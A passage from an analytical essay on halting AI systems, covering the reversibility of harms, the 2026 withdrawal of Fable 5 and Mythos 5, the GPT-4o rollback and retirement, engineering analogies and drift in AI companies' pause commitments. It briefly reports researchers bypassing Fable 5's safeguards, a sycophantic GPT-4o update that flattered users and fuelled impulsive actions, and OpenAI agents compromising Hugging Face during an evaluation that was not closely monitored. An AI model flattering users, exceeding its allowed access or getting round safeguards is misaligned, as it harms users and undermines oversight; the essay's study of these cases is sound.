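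The study looked at each conversation separately, so it has no data on recovery afterward. Nobody knows how many of the relationships recovered, or whether the people with false beliefs changed their minds a month later. The percentages are also probably too low, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back to tell it. The researchers found no case in which a user had regretted a moral judgment, but for the same reason, this is weak evidence that no users did.

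Warning signs appeared before people acted. In a typical case, the user kept asking what to say, Claude wrote a complete script, and the user called it perfect and said they would send it. Users who treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it were more likely to show signs of actual harm.

These signs are too common to justify a halt alone. Sharma and colleagues identified 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's actions, roughly 50 for every conversation with evidence that it had done so. The true ratio must be lower, because researchers can't see much of the regret, but stopping all of these conversations would interrupt many people who were getting help they wanted. A less disruptive response would be to lengthen the restoration window. For example, an assistant that sends messages itself could hold a break-up message for an hour, which would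 have helped the people who regretted theirs "instantly".

### Errors that stay in records

An error in a record lasts until somebody finds and corrects every copy. For example, an adviser might paste the pension assistant's incorrect comparison into a template letter, which would keep misleading members even after the fund had fixed the assistant and told every member it knew had been misled.

There seems to be very little research on how long such errors last. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) discusses how errors persist in information that passes through language models. A simpler study would collect invented citations or pieces of faulty code, note when someone publicly corrected each one, and count how often people used it afterwards. If such a study exists, it is not well known.

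Legal cases give some idea of whether effects last after a system stops. One incident that Perez discusses is "robodebt", an automated system that the Australian government used to send people false debt notices. The government had already stopped raising debts this way when a court set one of them aside in November 2019. Stopping the method had not cancelled the debt, and the person who supposedly owed it needed a court order.

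Copies make the effects of an AI system harder to undo. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face data it had collected without consent and any models built from that data. Perez points out that outsiders can't readily confirm such a deletion, because anyone can copy a model quickly and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law on intimate images published without consent, requires less. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

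Partial correction may only delay an error's spread. Suppose the fund finds and fixes 90% of the documents that contain the wrong comparison, but people keep reusing the rest, and the number of documents with the error doubles every month. The error will be as widespread as before in a little over three months.

Errors in records, however, are easier to detect early than most other effects of reliance. A librarian can look up a citation the day it appears, and a programmer can often catch faulty code by running tests before anyone uses it. The fund can search its letters for the assistant's wording. In these cases, people can find the errors while there is still time to correct them, provided somebody checks.

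There is also some evidence that people spread false claims less readily than one might fear. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, those the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory wrote much the same posts as they otherwise would have, while those it had talked out of one wrote noticeably more accurate ones.

### Incidents in which nothing stopped

There is little good evidence about what happens after a halt, partly because there are few halts to study. Perez found no halt in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he examined.

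Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without access to each other's answers. They first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Adjusted for chance, agreement was fairly weak, at 0.46 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though Perez notes that the adjustment is harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He resolved disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

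In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez coded no incident as impossible to stop.

The missing element depended heavily on the kind of harm. Authority was the missing element in 83% of cases of harm involving information, such as defamation or misinformation, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. Some of the physical harms came from advice. In 18 of the 51 cases where the technology was missing, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice.

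The 83% depends partly on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes. He treated them as legal gaps, although he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave the screening problem more weight would count many of these harms as technical. But the pension fund fits his general pattern, because the employee who reads members' complaints may be the first to suspect a fault, while only a manager who never sees them can suspend the assistant.

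Perez coded whether anything interrupted the system and did not follow the victims, so the 80% is not the share of harms that last. He also coded an incident as having no stop if the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. In one incident, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child, who had minor bruises. The mall docked its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop, even though the child presumably recovered quickly. Late halts like this one are the cases one would want to study, but the coding groups them with cases in which nobody did anything.

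### A study that would settle the question

None of the studies above measured the same people before they used an AI system, while they relied on it, and several times after it was gone. The Polish study tested unassisted skill during the period when AI was in use, and the Norwegian trial tested it after the AI was removed. A study that combined the two designs would show how much skill doctors lose and how quickly they regain it.

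To test whether the effects last, a trial could take clinics that already use AI on some days and remove it from a random half. Researchers would need figures from before the clinics adopted AI, which quality registries often hold. They would then measure unassisted detection during use and again one week, one month, three months and six months after the removal. Six measurements in two groups, with about 820 colonoscopies per group each time, would require nearly 10,000 colonoscopies. That is about twice as many as in the Norwegian trial, but a national registry could manage a trial of that size. Van de Sande and colleagues already want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and those audits would supply much of the data.

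Beliefs and decisions are harder to study, because nobody should give pension members wrong advice on purpose. But a fund that discovers a real fault has to contact its members, and it can't call them all on the first day. It should first call those with the fewest days left to cancel. Among members with the same number of days left, it could call in random order and later compare those it reached on the first day with those it reached on the tenth. It could also give some of them a brief notice and others a full explanation with figures.

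One month later, and again at six months, the fund would ask both groups what they believed about their old pension, whether they had cancelled, and what they had done with the money. If the two groups ended up in similar positions, a ten-day delay would be tolerable for that kind of advice. If they had similar beliefs but many more of the first group had their pensions back, the fund would know that a late correction can change people's beliefs but helps fewer of them recover their pensions than an early one.

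Withdrawals for other reasons could also show whether the effects last, if they come after long use. Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted almost three weeks, which would be long enough to see whether people returned to their old habits. But the model had been public for only three days, so people had had little time to lose those habits.

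## What stopping a system does to people who depend on it

The pension member relied on an answer, but people can also rely on an AI system being available. If they have dropped a human adviser or planned their work around the system, halting it can harm them even if every answer it gave was right. Some of that harm is irreversible. For example, pension members may miss the deadline for buying back missing years of contributions.

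### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

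Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

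The directive immediately barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it cut off every user, though its other models stayed available.

The government feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, but it never published a specific finding. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that, in further testing, several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

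Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but two security specialists took a similar view in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and thought the prompts supported defensive work. But it is hard to judge whether the halt was justified without the government's own evidence.

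Access came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return on other companies' cloud platforms later.

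Some of the loss to users continued after the halt ended, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that made it slightly less useful. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and this result partly supports her warning.

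### What users lost

Most of the evidence comes from people who wanted the models back. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and other early adopters. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought the halt left them less time to prepare before attackers make full use of AI. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse its decision.

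A defender who would have found a flaw on June 20 can usually still find it on July 5. The delay does lasting damage only if an attacker finds the flaw first, so the loss was probably small for most companies and could have been severe for a few. These statements include no example of a company that suffered an attack because it lacked the model.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that, for the work Amazon's researchers had done, the halt made little difference to attackers or defenders. If weaker models could find the same flaws, both groups could use those models instead. Defenders lost more on tasks that only Mythos could do, but those were also the tasks where helping attackers would have been most dangerous.

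Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is presumably the number of people who could use it, and few of them could have come to depend on it in three days.

An anonymous legal expert also raised a longer-term concern, telling Bloomberg Government that AI companies might stop cooperating voluntarily with government testing. Anthropic instead promised to give the government earlier access to its new models and provide staff to help test them. But it had strong reasons to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government had just switched off its newest products.

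A better measurement of a sudden withdrawal comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. But their later analysis, of more than 36,000 people, found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

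So whether the short-term effect was positive or negative depended on who lost access. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and many programmers could still remember how they had worked without it. People who have since learned to program with AI may have no earlier routine to go back to.

### The rollback, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the model's responses had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to reverse the update on April 28, first changing the model's standing instructions as a quick partial fix. It then took about a day to complete the full rollback so that the service would stay stable.

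This halt cost users very little because OpenAI could put back a version that they had been using the week before.

The next withdrawal was harder on users. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. After protests, OpenAI restored the model for paying users within a week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

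In a 2026 study of 1,482 social media posts from the protest, Huiqian Lai found that some people had built the model into their work and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that the lack of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The posts come from people who cared enough to write them, so they can't show how common either kind of dependence was.

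The two kinds differ in how far anyone can repair the loss. A writer can adapt her prompts to a new model in a few days or weeks. Someone who valued GPT-4o as a particular companion may not accept any other model as equivalent, however well it scores on tests, so that loss is closer to what Sunstein calls irreplaceable.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Free users could no longer select the model, so the share was higher among those who could. The people who had kept choosing it for six months were probably among the most attached.

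Users' distress is a real harm of halting a system, but the warmth and agreement that made the model risky may also have made people attached to it. If an operator weighs this distress when deciding whether to stop a system, the systems that foster the most dependence become the hardest to stop. That is a reason to give distress less weight in deciding whether to stop a system and more in deciding how, such as how much notice to give and what help to offer.

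### Stopping in the right order

Perez uses three older machines to explain why an abrupt stop is sometimes dangerous. The simplest is an escalator, where anyone can see the hazard and press the button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. But an emergency stop can make riders fall, so for ordinary halts some escalators use a "glide stop", which slows the steps within 60 inches. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would hurt people. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

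A chemical plant is harder to stop because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. When an American court halts work because of imminent danger, the law provides for a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner".

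On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

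The people affected also need to know what is happening. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response, and could not open the doors. Nobody had told them that the alarm had worked as designed, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Stopping an AI agent can leave work unfinished, such as a transfer it has requested but not yet checked, while stopping a chatbot can cause trouble by sending all its users elsewhere at once. Suppose the pension assistant answers 400 members a day and the fund's staff can take 60 calls. If half of those members phone instead, 140 a day don't get through, and after ten working days 1,400 are waiting. Some of them will be recent signers who need help to cancel before their 30 days run out, so an abrupt halt would shorten the restoration window of the people it was meant to protect.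 Before switching the assistant off, the fund should reserve a phone line for recent signers and tell them about it.

Operators also need to know what else depends on the system. In July 2013, a fire broke out on the lead locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply air to the brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A pension assistant might have a similar hidden role if it also flags suspicious transfer requests to the fraud team. An operator can find such roles by briefly switching the system off on a quiet day, with staff standing by.

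### What the law requires of someone who withdraws

American tort law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger, but it limits how a person may stop helping. Under section 324 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who takes charge of a helpless person can be liable for bodily harm if they stop helping and leave that person worse off than when they took charge, for example because the person gave up other chances of help. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

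Few AI halts would fall under section 324, because most users are not helpless and most losses are not bodily harm. The closest fit would be a service that encourages people in a mental health crisis to depend on it and then shuts down suddenly.

The rule is more useful for measuring the harm a halt does, because it compares people with their position before the help began. Suppose one member dropped her financial adviser when the assistant launched, and the adviser has since retired. A halt leaves her worse off than if the fund had never launched the assistant. Another member never had an adviser, so a halt mostly returns him to where he was. He loses something too, but she has the stronger claim to notice or a replacement. The *Ajayi* test supports this, since it gives people a reasonable opportunity to resume their position.

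Federal agencies have a broader duty to consider how people have relied on a policy before reversing it. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security moved to end DACA, a programme that allowed about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children to stay and work. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court set the decision aside by five votes to four, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme, for instance by starting degrees, careers and families.

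The government argued that nobody was entitled to rely on permission that lasted only two years at a time. The Court replied that this might make the reliance count for less, but the department still had to consider it. The department could still end the programme, but the Court suggested that the department could have considered giving people longer to reorganise their lives, or setting later end dates for those in the middle of a degree or a course of medical treatment.

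This duty does not bind private companies, and it might not have helped Fable's users either, because after three days they had no long-standing policy to rely on. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis is unstated. If it rested on the main export control statute, it would be exempt from this kind of review, because Congress has exempted decisions under that statute.

An operator could still adopt the requirement if it estimates before launch how much people will depend on the system, and updates that estimate as use grows. The pension fund could list the tasks members use the assistant for, the deadlines that might fall during a halt, and who would answer members' questions instead.

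### Halting development and halting a service

Some people argue that stopping AI does little harm because a stop is easy to reverse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She also thinks a halt in AI development is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

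The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that recent progress depends on rapid, self-reinforcing growth in investment. In this account, a pause would frighten investors and end that growth, leaving only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, to drive progress. But chips would keep improving during a pause and make a restart cheaper, so the argument better supports the claim that a pause would cause a long delay than the claim that it would stop progress permanently.

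A suspension of offshore drilling offers some evidence both for and against the view that the harm done by a halt is reversible. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for what was meant to be six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permitting fell sharply, and two drillers later went bankrupt. He cites an estimate by Amanda Hale that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. The moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill and the stricter rules that followed. Gulf oil production later reached record levels, but that recovery did not restore the bankrupt companies or necessarily help the workers who had lost their jobs.

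Grace's argument is about development, and it doesn't carry over to a service that people already use. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which one company stops research on more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and product work. The company resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause too. Its existing models could stay online throughout, so the pension fund's members might notice nothing. The main downside would be a delay in benefits that nobody depends on yet.

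Withdrawing a service can harm users in ways that restarting it doesn't undo. Fable 5 was easy to restart, since the model still existed and Anthropic wanted to sell it, but a quick restart doesn't help someone who missed a deadline while it was unavailable. Pausing training doesn't cut users off, so these losses are no argument against it. A halt condition should therefore specify whether it stops training or a service.

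### Alternatives to a full stop

Suppose the pension fund needs ten working days to audit its assistant. If the assistant is faulty, four members a day will sign bad swaps, and each will lose £60,000 unless they cancel in time. Another 20 members a day ask about a deadline that falls during the audit. One in ten of those who get no answer will miss the deadline and lose £5,000.

The fund could stop the assistant completely, refuse new users, block only questions about swaps, or give five days' notice before a full stop. The table assumes that half the members in each group are new users. It also assumes that, given notice, half the members who would have asked about the deadline after the stop ask before it instead.

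| Measure | Bad swaps prevented | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 40 | 20 |
| No new users | 20 | 10 |
| No answers about swaps | 40 | 0 |
| Five days' notice, then a full stop | 20 | 5 |

The full stop prevents losses of up to £2.4 million and causes losses of £100,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 4%. Blocking questions about swaps is better still, because it prevents just as many bad swaps and nobody misses a deadline. (It isn't free, since a few members, such as those with a serious illness, might do well to swap.)

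*Narrowing functions* works well only if the operator knows where the fault is and can separate it from the rest of the system. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature, but every car stayed on the road because the remedy was a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions. Fable 5's new classifier is a similar measure, but it was not ready on June 12. If Anthropic had been able to block the reported behaviour that afternoon, it might have had an alternative to offer the government.

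*Freezing new users* is more useful when dependence is the harm. A company worried about attachment to a companion model could stop accepting new users while keeping it running for existing ones. If 5% of the remaining users leave each month, 54% will be left after a year, and a later shutdown will affect fewer people. But those who stay may be the most dependent, so the total harm from a shutdown could fall more slowly than the number of users. A freeze makes little sense in the pension example, because an existing user can sign a bad swap as easily as a new one.

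*Giving notice* suits harms that build up slowly. It would have been a poor response to the reported bypass of Fable's safeguards, because attackers would have received the notice too. It can also backfire by leading members to rush into a swap while they can still ask about it.

Operators can combine these measures. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but allowed planes already in the air to complete their flights. The pension fund could similarly block questions about swaps at once, help members finish other forms they are halfway through, and give two weeks' notice before stopping everything else.

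Partial halts have to be prepared in advance. The June directive led to a full halt because Anthropic had not built a way to carry out a partial one. An operator that can only switch everything off will cause the most disruption each time a tripwire goes off, so it will be more tempted to ignore the tripwire. The fund should test its partial halts before launch, including whether a block on swap questions still works when members phrase them in unexpected ways.

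### Measuring the cost of a halt

To estimate how much a halt harms users, researchers need to know what people used the system for, what they did instead during the halt, and what losses remained afterward. Public statements mostly describe the halt itself, when people are most annoyed and least able to tell a delay from a permanent loss.

Anthropic may already hold some of this information for Fable 5. It required 30 days' retention of customer data for the model, and its records could show which customers moved to its other models on June 13 and which stopped. For Mythos, the partners could count the flaws they fixed each week before, during and after the withdrawal. They could also check whether, between June 12 and June 26, attackers exploited any flaw that the model later found easily, and even a few such cases would be better evidence than the letters.

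A company retiring a model could run a proper experiment by giving a random group of users an extra month and comparing them with everyone else. It would have to follow both groups after they had all lost the model, and ask about work, missed deadlines, wellbeing and what they had switched to. Giving some people extra time is easier to defend than cutting some off early, at least when the model isn't dangerous.

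Studies of rare losses need large samples. If 2% of users with extra time missed an important deadline, compared with 3% of the others, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A pension fund would struggle to find that many people, but a large AI company easily could.

The study should also report how the losses are distributed. An average loss of £50 could mean that everyone lost an hour's work, or that one user in a thousand lost £50,000. In the first case, the operator could reasonably halt the system on fairly weak evidence. In the second, it could often do the same if it had identified the few people at risk and arranged other help for them, such as a phone number that a person answers.

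## How halt definitions shift under operational pressure

Halts are disruptive, so operators have a reason to avoid them, and they can often do so without openly breaking their own rules. Suppose the pension fund has promised to suspend answers about swaps after two confirmed complaints in a month, and the second complaint arrives in the busiest week of the tax year. The fund could *amend the text* to require five complaints. It could *reclassify the event* by logging the complaint as a member's misunderstanding. It could *grant a waiver* and leave the assistant on until the tax year ends. Or it could *demand more proof* by deciding that a complaint counts as confirmed only after a full audit.

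The assistant stays on in every case, and only an amendment changes the text of the rule. Any of these decisions could be correct. The member may have misunderstood, and two complaints may be too few for a service that thousands of people use. So it can be hard to tell definitional drift from sensible judgment, a problem that engineers faced long before AI companies did.

### The launch constraint before Challenger

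The best-studied example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding gas damage on O-rings since 1981, although the design allowed for none. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept the damage. Each time, engineers looked for the cause, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and cleared the next flight. When that flight returned safely, they came to expect damage of that size. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept what their own earlier standards would have ruled out.

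After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through one O-ring and damaged its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident found that he then waived it for six flights in a row, and that *Challenger* left on its final flight with no record of a waiver or even of the constraint.

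Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives. A waiver was an authorised procedure, and Mulloy believed that engineers understood the damage and that the seals would hold. Other accounts blame individual managers more than she does, particularly for what they did on the evening before the launch. But if she is even partly right, honest staff who follow every procedure can still make a halt condition ineffective.

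That evening also shows how much a decision to halt depends on who has the burden of proof. The forecast was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. NASA managers challenged the data, and Thiokol's own managers overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that NASA had wanted proof that this one was unsafe. The engineers had data from too few cold flights to prove either.

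### Foam strikes before Columbia

In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the wing during launch. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

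In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the space shuttle's external tank hit one of the boosters. NASA had classified earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank as "in-flight anomalies", which someone had to resolve or explain before the next launch. This time, managers assigned an investigation without using that label and let flights continue before it was finished. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA was trying to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

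Calling the strikes a maintenance problem in effect classed the damage as reversible. That was true of every strike NASA had repaired, but those repairs didn't show what a larger piece would do to the wing. The pension fund could make the same mistake if it classed bad swaps as reversible because every member who had complained so far could still cancel.

### An open amendment

The European Union's limits on government borrowing are a better example than either accident of a rule whose wording changed. In 1997, EU governments agreed to keep annual deficits within 3% of GDP, and countries using the euro could face fines if they persistently exceeded that limit. France and Germany did so, but in November 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure that could have led to fines. In 2005, the EU amended the rules to allow longer deadlines and more mitigating circumstances, while keeping the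 3% figure.

Economists had long argued that the rules were too rigid for a downturn, so there was a respectable case for the amendment. But governments agreed to it only after the rules threatened the two largest economies in the euro area. A change can have both good reasons and suspicious timing, so neither one alone settles whether it is drift.

### Why work moves towards the limit of safety

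In a 1997 paper, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organisation can become less safe without anyone deciding that it should. He described the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload that staff cannot bear, and the limit of safety. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both move work towards the limit of safety. People notice costs and workload every day, but they usually can't see the limit of safety until someone crosses it.

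Rasmussen also thought layers of protection can hide the movement. Suppose the pension fund has a complaints line, a 30-day cancellation period, and a reviewer who reads a sample of answers. If the reviewer reads fewer answers, nothing bad happens at first, because members complain and cancel in time. But the staff who answer complaints may be cutting corners too, and the reviewer and the staff each assume the other will catch what they miss.

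The model contains no numbers, so it can't predict how fast a halt condition will drift, but it fits OpenAI's account of its monitoring. Before its agents compromised Hugging Face, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. That focus is reasonable when monitoring is expensive, but the agents were running a cybersecurity evaluation, which was apparently outside the areas of greatest focus.

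### Pilots who do not go around

Aviation researchers have measured how often people obey a halt condition under this kind of pressure. Airlines require an approach to be stable, with the right speed, path and rate of descent, by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. If it isn't, the pilots must *go around*, which means climbing away to try again or divert. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit group, found that about 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews go around in only about 3% of those. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in about 12 of them and break the rule by continuing the other 388.

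Most of these end in safe landings, so pilots have little reason to think they made a mistake. Going around takes fuel and time, and can itself be dangerous. But the Foundation also estimated that going around could have prevented 83% of the accidents it reviewed in which aircraft ran off the runway.

One response is to enforce the rule more strictly, and another is to replace it with one that pilots consider realistic. The Foundation's researchers recommended some of each, so they did not attribute the 97% non-compliance rate to the pilots alone. They could study the question only because flight recorders capture every approach, including those that end well. AI companies sometimes announce that they have halted something, but they rarely publish how often they reached a tripwire and continued.

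### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the longest public record of how an AI company's promise to stop has changed. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outstrip the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic allowed for loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

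Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, made the exception easier to meet because an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

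Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (both 2025) describe the policy in the same sentence, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. That summary does not show that version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for the next safety level, which no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated that level for Claude Opus 4 eight days after version 2.2 took effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. The change may have been sensible, since theft by insiders is very hard to prevent, but its timing made it look like drift.

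Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, from February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The policy now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports, with provision for external review. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is a much weaker tripwire than a test result, because the company itself judges whether both conditions are met.

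Anthropic (2026) presented the update as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. It also argued that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

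None of these reasons is that the models had become less dangerous. The argument about competitors concerns how much a halt by one company would achieve, which is a legitimate consideration. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Presumably it had become less confident that rivals and governments would follow.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defends the update in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments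 worthless. Williams and Freund see value in a company being honest about its constraints, but worry that rivals will respond by weakening their own policies.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had the power to revise its old promise from the start. The promise therefore gave outsiders limited assurance, since Anthropic could remove it as soon as it became hard to keep.

At least one later change added oversight instead of loosening the policy. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, the power to request external review of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). With revisions that frequent, an outsider needs a good record of changes to know which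 way the policy is moving.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out in advance how a rival's behaviour could lead it to relax its requirements. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI also sets three conditions:

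1. the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

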